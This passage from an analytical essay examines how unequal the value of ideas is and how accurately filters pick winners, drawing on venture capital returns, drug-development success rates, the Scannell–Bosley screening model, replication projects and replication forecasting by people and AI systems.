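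Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, got a different result by fitting a power law directly to the profitable investments among 1,808 early ones. The density exponent was about 2.3, which is a tail index of 1.3. Othman rejected a lognormal because it made the best return, more than 100 times the investment, almost impossible. A tail index of 1.3 implies a finite mean, so adding randomly chosen deals reduces risk without raising the expected return.

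In the same study, the average of all 1,808 investments beat 74% of simulated portfolios of 10 randomly chosen investments, after fees. Most random portfolios end up below average because they miss the few big winners, while a few do extremely well. Before fees, their expected return equals the whole market's, and an investor with any real skill would do better, so the result does not show that selection fails.

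Koh and Othman (2020), in *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*, studied the records of 10,665 AngelList investors. Each extra company in a portfolio was associated with an average annual return about 0.07 percentage points higher, which they took as evidence for an infinite mean. They acknowledge that better investors may simply make more investments. Averaging annual rates would also give larger portfolios higher average returns even if the mean were finite. Suppose one company returns nothing and another returns eight times the investment after three years. Two investors who hold one each have annual returns of -100% and 100%, an average of zero. An investor who splits the same money between both gets back four times the investment, or 59% a year.

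AngelList had a commercial interest in the conclusion. In their paper, Koh and Othman recommend the AngelList Access Fund, which invested broadly across the platform and usually had a minimum investment of $125,000. Many of the returns were also unrealised, based on a startup's latest valuation rather than a sale.

The investor Tyler Tringas, who ran a fund with a different strategy, replied to the 2019 argument in *On Indexing*. He pointed out that investing in everyone with an idea would do badly. If "credible" means that a venture capital fund is leading the round, the strategy relies on that fund's selection. He also argued that returns are extreme partly because venture capitalists push startups to spend quickly and grow fast, which makes both huge success and failure more likely.

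Later evidence suggests that investors can recognise good deals to some extent. Karlsen, Kisseleva and colleagues found that differences between individual investors explain an important part of the variation in returns on early private investments. The more successful investors knew more about the industry and the startup. Othman (2025), in *The Truth About Check Sizing*, analysed more than 15,000 seed investments. When fund managers invested less than half their usual amount, their average return was 1.17 times that of typical investments. Othman's explanation is that popular startups limit how much each investor can put in. When managers invested more than twice their usual amount, presumably because they were more confident, their average return was only 1% higher than that of typical investments. He found no lasting skill at sizing investments among 56 managers. If his explanation is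 right, the shared opinion of many investors predicted success better than one investor's extra confidence did, and an investor cannot buy an equal share of every good deal.

A seed investor can lose only the money invested, so accepting many candidates is more attractive than it would be if a bad choice could cause wider harm. In general, whether accepting many candidates is worthwhile also depends on the cost of each trial and how accurate the evaluator is.

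### The ideas that never enter the data

Every estimate in this section comes from ideas that had already passed a filter. Patent data cover only inventions that someone thought worth patenting. Giuri and Mariani (2007), in *Inventors and invention processes in Europe*, note that inventors do not patent all inventions and that not all inventions reach the market. Startups in investment data had already received funding from an investor. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight*, fewer than one firm in 2,000 reaches a stock market listing or a successful acquisition, yet most research on fast-growing firms uses samples of firms that investors had already funded.

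Value could be much more unequal across ideas than across patents, because patent data leave out ideas that were never patented. If one idea in 20 led to a patent and the others were worth nothing, the top 10% of patents would be the top 0.5% of ideas. Those ideas would hold the 48% to 93% of value that Scherer and Harhoff found in the top tenth.

A more accurate filter narrows the spread of values more. If raw ideas have a σ of 2 and a perfect filter accepts the best 10%, the accepted ideas have a σ of only 0.82. If the filter's scores correlate at only 0.3 with log value, the accepted 10% have a σ of 1.92, almost the same as the raw ideas. Patent data contain only the accepted ideas, so we can't tell from them how accurate the filter was or how much the rejected ideas would have been worth.

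Development spending creates a bias in the other direction. Giuri and Mariani explain that turning an invention into a product takes investment in manufacturing, technology and marketing. Companies are likely to invest more in inventions they expect to succeed, which can widen the gap in profits between two ideas that were initially almost equally good. The log-spread of 1.2 to 2.8 therefore describes what selected inventions earned after development, and the spread among untested proposals could be larger or smaller.

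## Success rates and screening accuracy in drug discovery

Patent and startup data leave out most rejected ideas. Drug development data include more of the failures, because US law requires companies to register their clinical trials, and most of the drugs they test in people never reach the market. Drug companies also face much the same problem as a laboratory with thousands of AI-generated proposals. They use cheap, unreliable tests to narrow a huge number of candidates to the few that get an expensive, more reliable test.

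### From the library to approval

A project often starts with a library of chemical compounds, which researchers test against a protein they think contributes to a disease. Usually fewer than 1% of the compounds show useful activity. Chemists modify the best ones, and biologists test the modified compounds in cells and animals. Those that pass enter human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, and Phase III repeats that test in more patients, often against existing treatments.

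Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, traced what happened to more than 21,000 compounds between 2000 and 2015. They counted each combination of a drug and a disease as a separate programme. The table compares their results for company-sponsored programmes with newer figures for 2014 to 2023 from the data firm Citeline, which its parent company published in Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

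| Step | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | Citeline data, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I to Phase II | 66% | 47% |
| Phase II to Phase III | 58% | 28% |
| Phase III to approval | 59% | 51% |
| Phase I to approval | 13.8% | 6.7% |

Multiplying the three rates in the first column gives 23%, which is higher than the overall rate of 13.8% because the two calculations treat unfinished programmes differently. A programme still in Phase II counts as a success in Phase I, but Wong and colleagues leave it out of the overall rate because its outcome is not yet known.

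Most of the gap between 13.8% and 6.7% probably comes from the method. Wong and colleagues followed each programme through all its phases, and if a drug had reached a later phase but the record of an earlier one was missing, they assumed the drug had passed the earlier phase. Earlier researchers calculated a rate for each phase from the transitions they could observe, then multiplied the rates together. That method gives only 6.9% on Wong and colleagues' data. Citeline's 6.7% is also a product of phase rates, so it is better to compare it with the 10.4% that pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* gives for 2014. On that comparison, the success rate has fallen by about a third.

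Success rates also vary widely by disease. Wong and colleagues found an overall rate of 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. For the newer data, Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives rates from 4.5% for respiratory diseases to 19.1% for blood diseases.

A drug programme that stops has not necessarily failed scientifically. Norstella notes that companies drop many drugs because a competitor is ahead or has a better product. It also attributes part of the decline in success rates to companies taking on diseases that are harder to treat instead of copying existing drugs. If so, a falling success rate could accompany more valuable research.

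### How unequally approved drugs sell

Approval is only a minimum standard, and approved drugs differ greatly in what they earn. Grabowski and Vernon, in *The Distribution of Sales Revenues from Pharmaceutical Innovation*, studied the 110 new drugs introduced in the United States between 1988 and 1992. They had 7 to 11 years of actual sales data for each drug and projected sales for the rest of a 20-year market life. The top tenth of drugs accounted for 56% of the sales.

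Their earlier study of 64 drugs from 1980 to 1984 estimated profits before subtracting research costs. The top tenth of drugs earned 48% of the total, and the bottom half earned 8%. Peak annual US sales were $50 million for the median drug, $150 million for the average drug, and more than $700 million for drugs in the top tenth.

If sales and profits are lognormal, the shares earned by the top tenth of drugs imply that σ, the standard deviation of log sales or profits, is about 1.2 for the earlier drugs and 1.4 for the later ones. Both values are near the bottom of the range for inventions in the previous section. Under the same assumption, the top 1% of drugs would earn 14% to 19% of the total.

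Drug revenue has remained concentrated in a minority of products. According to *Pharmaceutical blockbusters* (2023), 21% of the drugs that the 20 largest companies launched between 2011 and 2020 became blockbusters (drugs with annual sales above $1 billion). Blockbusters brought in about 70% of those companies' revenue.

At the other end, many approved drugs are rarely prescribed. Manfouo and Seifert (2025), in *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval*, followed 190 drugs that reached the German market between 2004 and 2011. Only 49% appeared among the 3,000 most prescribed medicines in the ten years after approval. Some of the others treat rare diseases or are mainly for hospital use, so low prescription numbers don't prove they are useless. But Manfouo and Seifert also cite an analysis of drugs approved from 2011 to 2017, in which German assessors found an added benefit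 over existing treatment in only 30%.

It can make sense for a company to launch a drug even if sales will never repay the research. Grabowski and Vernon explain that by the time a company knows how good a drug is, it has already spent most of the research money, so launching is worthwhile if sales will cover the remaining costs.

Sales are an imperfect measure of medical value, since they depend on prices, insurance and the number of patients. A cheap drug that cures a rare disease may bring in less revenue than an expensive one that slightly improves the treatment of a common disease.

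### A low hit rate is not a heavy tail

A heavy tail requires successes to differ greatly in value, so a low success rate alone doesn't establish one. Suppose one lottery ticket in 15 pays $100 and the rest pay nothing. The success rate is about 6.7%, the same as for drugs entering Phase I, but every winning ticket is worth the same. Someone who buys more tickets wins more often but never wins a bigger prize.

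Drug development has unpredictable results because few programmes lead to approval and sales are skewed among the drugs that are approved. For a company with 100 programmes in Phase I, each with a 6.7% chance of approval, the standard deviation of total sales would be about 37% of the average if all approved drugs sold equally well, and about 102% if their sales varied with σ = 1.4. Grabowski and Vernon expect results to vary a lot even for large companies with diverse portfolios.

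The distinction also affects how a company should judge its filter. In the lottery, a filter that doubles the hit rate doubles the value. In drug development, a company could raise its hit rate by making close copies of successful drugs, yet lose money by missing a much better one. On the figures above, about one Phase I programme in 150 produces a drug in the top tenth of approved drugs. A filter that rejected those programmes would barely change the approval rate but would remove about half of the sales.

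Drugs that copy an existing mechanism can still sell well. *Pharmaceutical blockbusters* finds that most blockbusters are not the first drug with their mechanism. Grabowski and Vernon write that the top sellers of the 1980s were usually the first or second drug in a new chemical class. Both can be true because the second drug in a class is often the better one.

### A model of screening

The inflation-adjusted cost of discovering a drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools improved greatly over much of that period. In the 1980s and 1990s, for example, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make rose perhaps 800-fold. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) proposed that costs rose because the tests became worse at predicting what would work in people, even as researchers became able to test far more candidates.

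Their model gives each candidate a score on a test, such as an experiment in mice, and a true outcome, meaning how well it would do in people. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between them is the predictive validity ρ.

Candidates pass if they score above a threshold. If the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, 1% pass, and if it is 3.09, 0.1% pass. To find one candidate to take forward, a company must test about 100 at the first threshold and 1,000 at the second. Scannell and Bosley therefore treat strictness and throughput (the number of candidates a company can test) as the same variable.

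A candidate counts as good if its true outcome exceeds a second threshold. Raising this threshold makes good candidates rarer. It rises, for example, when existing treatments improve, because a new drug has to beat them.

The two thresholds divide the candidates into four groups: good ones that pass, bad ones that pass, good ones that fail and bad ones that fail. The true positive rate is the share of good candidates that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of bad candidates that pass. The table shows how 1,000 candidates divide into these groups if 100 are good and the filter passes the 100 with the highest scores.

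| | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates that pass | 69 | 27 |
| Bad candidates that pass | 31 | 73 |
| True positive rate | 69% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 3.4% | 8.1% |

The two rates determine how much the filter improves the odds:

odds after the filter = odds before the filter × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

Before the filter, there is one good candidate for every nine bad ones. At ρ = 0.9, the filter multiplies the odds by about 20, which gives just over two good candidates for every bad one. At ρ = 0.4, it multiplies them by 3.3, so bad candidates still outnumber good ones by nearly three to one. With several stages, the multipliers can be multiplied together, as long as each stage's rates are for the candidates that reach it.

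### Better tests or more candidates

Scannell and Bosley found that when good candidates are rare, raising ρ by 0.1 often helps more than testing ten times as many candidates. The table illustrates this for a pool in which 1% of candidates are good, showing the share of passing candidates that are good under three policies.

| Starting validity | Pass the top 0.1% | Test ten times as many, pass the top 0.01% | Raise ρ by 0.1, pass the top 0.1% |
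|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| ρ = 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 23% |
| ρ = 0.8 | 72% | 91% | 93% |

Testing more candidates helps a lot if the test is good but achieves almost nothing if it is poor, because the very highest scores are then nearly all due to luck. The middle row also shows how a company could spend heavily on faster screening and end up worse off. If it replaced a test with ρ = 0.5 with a faster one with ρ = 0.4 and screened ten times as many candidates, the share of good candidates among those that passed would fall from 23% to 21%.

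Researchers would rarely notice such a change. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a follow-up article by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, points out that telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 takes a sample size in the hundreds. It estimates that the same difference, across all the work before human trials, could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters Phase I. A manager can easily count the compounds a team has screened, but can only guess at ρ.

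Scannell and Bosley also suggest why validity might decline over time. A test that predicts human results well soon leads to good drugs, and then companies have less reason to work on that disease. The remaining diseases are those with poor tests, which researchers keep using because they have nothing better. This is a hypothesis about the history of the industry, and the model shows only that the effect could be large enough to explain the rise in costs.

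### Several tests in a row

A company with a weak test can add more tests. Scannell and Bosley compared three ways to do this. In their comparison, a tenth of candidates were good, each test's threshold was set at the top tenth of all candidates, and any two tests were as correlated with each other as each was with the outcome.

| Process | Candidates screened for each good one found |
|---|---|
| One test, ρ = 0.9 | 14 |
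| Two tests, ρ = 0.7 | 33 |
| Three tests, ρ = 0.6 | 70 |

If 100 of 1,000 candidates are good, about 70 of those pass the single accurate test, 30 pass both of the weaker tests, and 14 pass all three of the weakest. Candidates that pass the single test are also more likely to be good than those that pass either sequence. Every extra test rejects some good candidates, so a long sequence of mediocre tests can look rigorous and still discard most of them.

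A second test adds more when its errors are independent of the first test's, but few then pass both, so the company has to screen more candidates. If the second test correlates strongly with the first but weakly with the outcome, adding it can lower the share of good candidates among those that pass. Agreement between two tests is therefore not evidence that either predicts the outcome.

### When better tests stop helping

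Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, replaced the division into good and bad drugs with a continuous measure of commercial and technical success. They also separated error in measuring a trial's endpoint from error caused by an endpoint that poorly predicts the drug's eventual success. Enrolling more patients makes the measurement more accurate but doesn't make the endpoint a better predictor.

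In the single-trial example, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the chance that a drug that passed would earn a positive return from about 2.8% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 18%. Raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.9 produced a relative gain of only 1.5%.

The gain shrinks so much because the filter is lenient. The trial passes 39% of candidates whatever its validity, but only 2.3% of all candidates can earn a positive return. Even with a perfect test, less than 6% of the candidates that pass would be good, and a test with ρ = 0.8 already comes within about 2% of that limit. With the strict filter in the earlier table, increasing ρ from 0.8 to 0.9 raised the share of good candidates from 72% to 93%. Improving an already accurate test is therefore worthwhile only if the company uses it to select strictly.

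The fixed 39% also means that a test's quality can't be judged from its pass rate. Two trials can pass the same share of drugs while one gives much more information about which drugs will succeed. The standard method of valuing a drug project multiplies pass rates together, so using a better test doesn't raise the project's estimated value. Mellnik and Scannell think this is one reason investors put too little money into improving tests.

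They then linked four stages to represent the work from animal tests to approval, with ρ rising from 0.5 at the first stage to 0.8 at the last. About 5% of the initial candidates could earn a positive return. Of the 7.6% that passed all four stages, 38% could. Most approved drugs in the model therefore earn less than other investments would, which fits the weak sales of many real drugs.

### What happens when the curves are not normal

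For their main results, Scannell and Bosley assume that scores and outcomes are jointly normal. They repeated the analysis with other distributions and report that the results were often similar, sometimes identical, and sometimes different in predictable ways.

A heavy tail of value does not by itself change the error rates. Suppose that a drug's value is lognormal and that its logarithm has correlation ρ with the score. A cut-off in value is then also a cut-off in the logarithm, so the same candidates count as good. The heavy tail affects only the size of the loss from each error, which the model does not include.

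The assumption about the highest scores is more important. In the normal model, a higher score always means a better expected outcome, so a stricter filter always helps at least a little. Real tests can be unreliable among the highest scores, where some candidates score well because of a flaw in the test.

In virtual screening, a docking program estimates how well each molecule in a computerised library would fit into a protein, and chemists make and test only the molecules with the best scores. Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco found that larger libraries brought better hits, but also molecules that scored well only because of scoring errors.

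Suppose one molecule in a million gets a false score higher than any real one, and the chemists test the top 1,000. In a library of 10 million molecules, ten of those 1,000 have false scores. In a library of a billion, all of them do. The program's overall correlation with the truth is almost the same in both cases, because one molecule in a million hardly affects it. A large search therefore needs a second check with different errors, or a look at why the top candidates scored so well. Drug researchers already use separate tests to catch compounds that interfere with the first test.

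### Do real filters behave like the model?

Nobody can measure ρ directly across all the candidates a company considers, because companies test only a tiny fraction in people, and those have already passed earlier tests. If ρ is 0.5 across all candidates, it is only about 0.18 among those that score in the top 1%, because their scores are so similar. A low correlation among accepted candidates is therefore weak evidence against the filter that selected them.

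The historical evidence is less direct. Scannell and colleagues compare two periods of antibacterial research. In the 1930s, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in living animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies screened about 10 million compounds against isolated bacterial targets but had less success. The difference in testing methods may not explain the whole gap, because the earlier researchers may also have had easier discoveries left to make.

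Cancer research shows that a test can be accurate for some problems and misleading for others. For decades, researchers looked for drugs that killed fast-growing cancer cells in the laboratory. The drugs they found cured many childhood leukaemias but did little for most patients with advanced, slower-growing cancers. Some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Scannell and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted the result, because this difference in growth rates was already known in the 1960s.

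Success rates also vary widely between types of drug. One analysis they cite covered about 10,000 drugs and found some groups in which every candidate succeeded, such as proton pump inhibitors for duodenal ulcers, and others in which every candidate failed. Differences in the tests may explain part of this. But the analysis divided the drugs into about 15,000 combinations of mechanism and disease, so many groups were small and some perfect records would occur by chance.

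Human genetics gives a clearer test of a filter. If a disease is more or less common in people with a particular variant of a gene, a drug that acts on that gene's protein is more likely to affect the disease. Scannell and colleagues report that drug projects with this kind of genetic support are roughly twice as likely to succeed as those without it. Evidence from disorders caused by a single gene appears much more predictive than evidence from studies that scan the whole genome for small effects.

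The model suggests that even a weak filter can double the success rate. If 10% of Phase I programmes have genetic support and 6.7% of all programmes succeed, a twofold difference means success rates of about 12% with support and 6% without. A normally distributed score that selected the same share of programmes and produced the same success rates would have a ρ of only about 0.2. Such a filter is still valuable when good candidates are rare, although most of the candidates it accepts will fail.

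Choosing the right patients has a similar effect. Wong and colleagues found an overall success rate of 10.3% for trials that used a biological marker to select patients, compared with 5.5% for trials that did not. Using a marker makes the trial more likely to detect a benefit that only some patients get, without improving the drug itself. The comparison isn't controlled, though, since companies seldom use such markers outside cancer research.

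AstraZeneca changed its selection criteria after reviewing its own failed projects. Under its "5R" framework, the company assesses whether a project has the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. Its researchers also concluded that rewarding teams for the quantity of their work had sometimes been counterproductive. This is consistent with the model, since a team rewarded for its number of candidates has a reason to use a lenient test. But a company that adopts new criteria usually also changes its staff, its methods and the diseases it works on, so a later improvement in its success rate could not be attributed to the filter alone.

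### Drugs discovered with AI

Early trial results for AI-discovered drugs are encouraging on safety but inconclusive on effectiveness. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) compared AI and non-AI programmes at small drug companies. In the most recent three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase I, well above the rate for the others. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few AI programmes had finished Phase III to compare.

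AI seems to have improved the molecules more than the choice of targets, perhaps because most of these programmes used it to design a molecule for a known target and fewer used it to find the target. That may explain the pattern, because a well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe and to behave predictably in the body, whereas success in Phase II depends heavily on whether the target matters for the disease.

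An improvement in Phase I alone would still be useful. With Citeline's rates for the later steps, increasing Phase I success from 47% to 75% would raise the overall chance of approval from 6.7% to 10.6%. That assumes the extra drugs that pass Phase I succeed at the later steps as often as the rest. Roland argues from the data that if AI had merely pushed weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II, and they did not.

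But the sample is small, and companies that use AI may differ from their peers in other ways. Industry-wide success rates have not improved, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that trials took longer in 2025.

BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* describes a separate analysis by the data firm PitchBook, which put Phase II success at 40% for AI-focused companies, compared with an industry average of 29%. Those companies had completed only ten trials in total. Even if all ten had been Phase II trials, four successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

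## How many published findings replicate, and who can predict it

Drug companies often choose projects based on published laboratory results, some of which are wrong. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, report that the ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 potential drugs reported to slow the disease in mice and found that none worked. Eight of them failed in clinical trials that cost millions and involved thousands of people.

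A replication tests a published claim again with new data. Projects that try to replicate many findings can measure how often an idea that seemed to work was a false positive, which citation counts cannot show.

### The main projects

The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008 (*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, 2015). Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 18 experiments from two leading economics journals (*Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, 2016), then 21 social science experiments from Nature and Science (*Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, 2018). Errington and colleagues repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent cancer papers.

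The largest project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. It is part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA.

In the table, a replication counts as successful if its result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time.

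| Project | Positive findings tested | Replicated | Size of replication effects relative to originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, psychology | 97 studies | 36% | 49% |
| Camerer and colleagues, economics | 18 studies | 61% | 66% |
| Camerer and colleagues, *Nature* and *Science* | 21 studies | 62% | About 50% |
| Errington and colleagues, cancer biology | 97 effects | 43% | 15% |
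| Tyner and colleagues, SCORE | 164 papers | 49% | 42% |

The cancer figures cover only the experiments the team could finish. The team had planned 193, but the original papers often left out details of the methods, and some original researchers did not share data or materials.

Results hold up much better when researchers reanalyse the original data. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) checked 110 recent papers for the Institute for Replication. They reproduced more than 85% of the published claims from the authors' own data and code. When they changed the analysis in reasonable ways, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant, and the median effect was 99% of its published size.

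A reanalysis reuses the original sample, along with any luck in it, which may be why effects shrink so much more in new data. But the papers also differ. Brodeur and colleagues chose journals that require authors to share data, and most of the papers were not experiments. When their teams added new data, such as a later wave of a survey, 87% of significant estimates held up.

SCORE researchers also reanalysed original data. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts each tested the original question on the same data, and they reached the original conclusion 74% of the time.

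### How selection inflates effects

Suppose a treatment raises a test score by 0.2 standard deviations, and many laboratories each compare 50 treated people with 50 untreated ones. Their estimates will vary around 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2, so an estimate has to reach about 0.39 to be significant. About one laboratory in six will get an estimate that high, and those estimates will average 0.50. If journals publish only the significant results, the treatment will look two and a half times as effective as it is, even though no laboratory has made a mistake. This is a form of the winner's curse, which also affects the top-scored proposals in an unreliable ranking.

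Published results show signs of this selection. Brodeur and colleagues found unusually many published test results just past the threshold for significance, but no such excess in their reanalyses.

False positives add to the shrinkage in effect sizes. Camerer and colleagues estimated that 67% of the *Nature* and *Science* findings were real and that the real effects were 71% of their published size. Together, these estimates imply that effects in the replications should average 48% of their published size, close to the 50% they observed. False positives and exaggerated real effects therefore seem to matter about equally.

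Selection also distorts the tail by making large effects look more common than they are. Suppose laboratories test 1,000 treatments in the same way, and the true effect is 0.8 for ten of them and 0.2 for the rest. About 31 treatments will appear to have an effect above 0.6, but only about 8 of those will have a true effect of 0.8. A count of large effects in the journals will therefore be about three times the true number.

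The truly large effects will also stand out less in the published estimates, which average 0.81 for the large effects and 0.50 for the small ones. The large effects therefore look only 1.6 times as large as the small ones, when they are really four times as large. The psychology data fit this pattern. The standard deviation of effect sizes was 47% of the mean in the original studies and 130% in the replications, although sampling error accounts for some of that spread.

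### Does a failed replication mean the finding was wrong?

A replication with too few participants can miss a real effect. In the example above, a team that believed the published effect of 0.50 would recruit 84 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting it. Because the true effect is 0.2, the team would actually have about a 25% chance of detecting it.

Camerer and colleagues designed the *Nature* and *Science* replications to reduce this problem. When a first attempt failed, they collected more data until they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the published size. Even so, 38% of the findings did not replicate.

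Low power could still explain some of the failed replications in SCORE. The median replication had a sample of 545 and the median effect was a correlation of 0.10, which a sample of that size would detect only about 65% of the time. The blog Replication Index notes that a 50% replication rate is compatible with most original studies having found an effect in the right direction. SCORE's 49% replication rate implies that about 53% of the findings were real if replications detect 90% of real effects, and about 81% if they detect only 60%.

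Conditions may also have changed since the original study. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 American study that used President Obama to test political behaviour. Someone repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The SCORE teams used original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance, but an important difference could still go unnoticed.

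For almost 10% of the SCORE papers, the replication found a significant result in the opposite direction. If none of the effects were real, chance would produce only about 2.5%, so some of the reversals probably come from differences between the studies or flaws in one of them. Even if the original result was correct, a finding that disappears when conditions change slightly is less valuable than it seemed for someone choosing ideas.

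The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, which lets an exaggerated original result make up for a weak replication. The lowest came from requiring the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error, so a replication that accurately measures a smaller effect fails.

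The shrinkage is clear without any such definition. The replication effect was smaller than the original in 80% of SCORE papers, 83% of the psychology studies and 92% of the cancer effects. If the original effects were unbiased, about half of the replication effects should be smaller.

### How well people and machines predict replication

In a prediction market on replication, researchers trade contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. The price is roughly the group's estimate of the probability. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects that had run such markets and surveyed the traders. The earliest project, by Dreber and colleagues in 2015, covered 40 of the psychology findings. Its markets were right 70% of the time and its surveys 58%.

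SCORE tested two more methods. Replication Markets used surveys and trading, while repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim before forecasting. Mody and colleagues report the results in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (2026). The Center for Open Science ran a public competition for automated forecasts, and *Predicting Replicability Challenge* gives the median results of its first two rounds.

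| Forecasts | Findings | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Markets, Gordon and colleagues | 103 | 73% |
| Surveys, Gordon and colleagues | 103 | 66% |
| Replication Markets, SCORE | 37 | 73% |
| repliCATS, SCORE | 37 | 68% |
| Automated methods, round 1 | 132 | 51% |
| Automated methods, round 2 | 130 | 63% |

About half of the findings replicated in each set that Gordon and colleagues or the competition used, so guessing would be right about half the time. People can therefore predict replication to some extent, but they are too optimistic. Traders in the markets that Gordon and colleagues studied expected 63% of findings to replicate, but only 49% did.

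If a finding replicates when some normally distributed underlying strength exceeds a threshold, these results can be converted into ρ, the predictive validity used in the drug-screening model. This gives a ρ of about 0.7 for the pooled markets, 0.55 for both SCORE methods and 0.35 for the automated methods in round 2.

Much of the forecasters' success may come from simple statistical clues. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. In the economics project, only one of the eight findings with a p-value below 0.01 failed to replicate. The p-value and sample size also predicted replication better than other researchers' opinions. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, a forecast based only on the p-value was right 76% of the time, compared with 69% for the final market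 price.

Expertise seems to matter little. In the COVID-19 project, beginners who used a structured discussion judged 69% of claims correctly and experienced participants judged 61% correctly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Open Science Collaboration found that surprising results replicated less often, while the original team's experience made almost no difference.

Automated forecasts have a mixed record. Rajtmajer and colleagues report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (2026) that none of three AI systems built for SCORE could tell replicable claims from the rest. Entrants in the Center for Open Science's Predicting Replicability Challenge did better after they received more replication results to train on. In round 2, 78% of the claims that models rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth, according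 to *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. In round 3, which used 41 claims about health behaviour, the figures were 61% and 29%, and only 8 of the 15 teams did better than a forecast of 50% for every claim. These figures use each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known, so they are probably somewhat inflated.

There is little evidence on how well language models alone predict replication. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models simulate the participants in 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best model had an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found. If "replicable" was the positive category, predicting that all 14 studies would replicate would have scored 78%. The models tested,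 which included GPT-4o, are also far behind current ones.

Combining people and machines may help predict which findings will replicate. Chakravorti and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, found that markets with both human and artificial traders usually matched or beat markets with artificial traders alone.

### Predicting results that do not exist yet

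Someone judging a proposal has to predict whether the idea will work at all, without the p-value and estimated effect that a replication forecaster can get from the original result.

*Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's next-generation social science programme* describes a test closer to judging proposals, in which 39 participants forecast the outcomes of 22 new hypotheses. There was little evidence that they could do so accurately. The researchers note that the task was harder without p-values, that the sample was small, and that experts in some earlier surveys had predicted new results successfully. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that proposals are unpredictable, but we can't infer how well people would judge proposals from how accurately they forecast replications.

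Replication forecasters sort findings into two groups of about equal size, whereas a filter on proposals may be meant to find the best one in 100. A forecaster could be right about most findings without being able to pick out the most valuable one.

### Replication and the value of ideas

Researchers seem to cite findings that fail to replicate no less often than findings that replicate. The Open Science Collaboration rated the importance of each study using several indicators, including citations. The correlation between importance and successful replication was -0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. This tests citations only indirectly, but it is consistent with researchers continuing to cite the retracted papers as legitimate.

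If replication failures are unrelated to citations, they make the value of papers only somewhat more unequal. Within a field, the top 1% of papers receive 12% of citations. If citations measured value, but a random half of all papers were worth nothing, the top 1% would hold about 18% of the value. The large differences in value would still be among true findings, and a replication rate, like the approval rate for drugs, does not measure those differences. Effect sizes do not measure them well either, since a small effect on survival can matter more than a large effect on a test score.

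A higher replication rate is not always better. Tyner and colleagues write that nobody knows the best rate, because exploring unlikely ideas produces many false leads and an occasional large reward. They think a high rate matters more when people are about to apply the findings in policy or practice.

Replication projects also reveal little about false negatives, because they mostly retest positive results. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine for choosing which treatments to test in patients, and say that its performance needs more study. The cancer project did retest 15 results originally reported as showing no effect, and four were significant the second time. In the earlier example, five out of six laboratories would find no significant effect from a treatment that works. Any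 that then abandoned the treatment would leave no published finding to replicate.

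## Trials that test many ideas on one measure

A company that tries a thousand small changes to its website learns about the failures as well as the successes, unlike a replication project. It runs an A/B test on each change, showing the changed version to one random group of users and the old version to another, then comparing the groups on the same measure.

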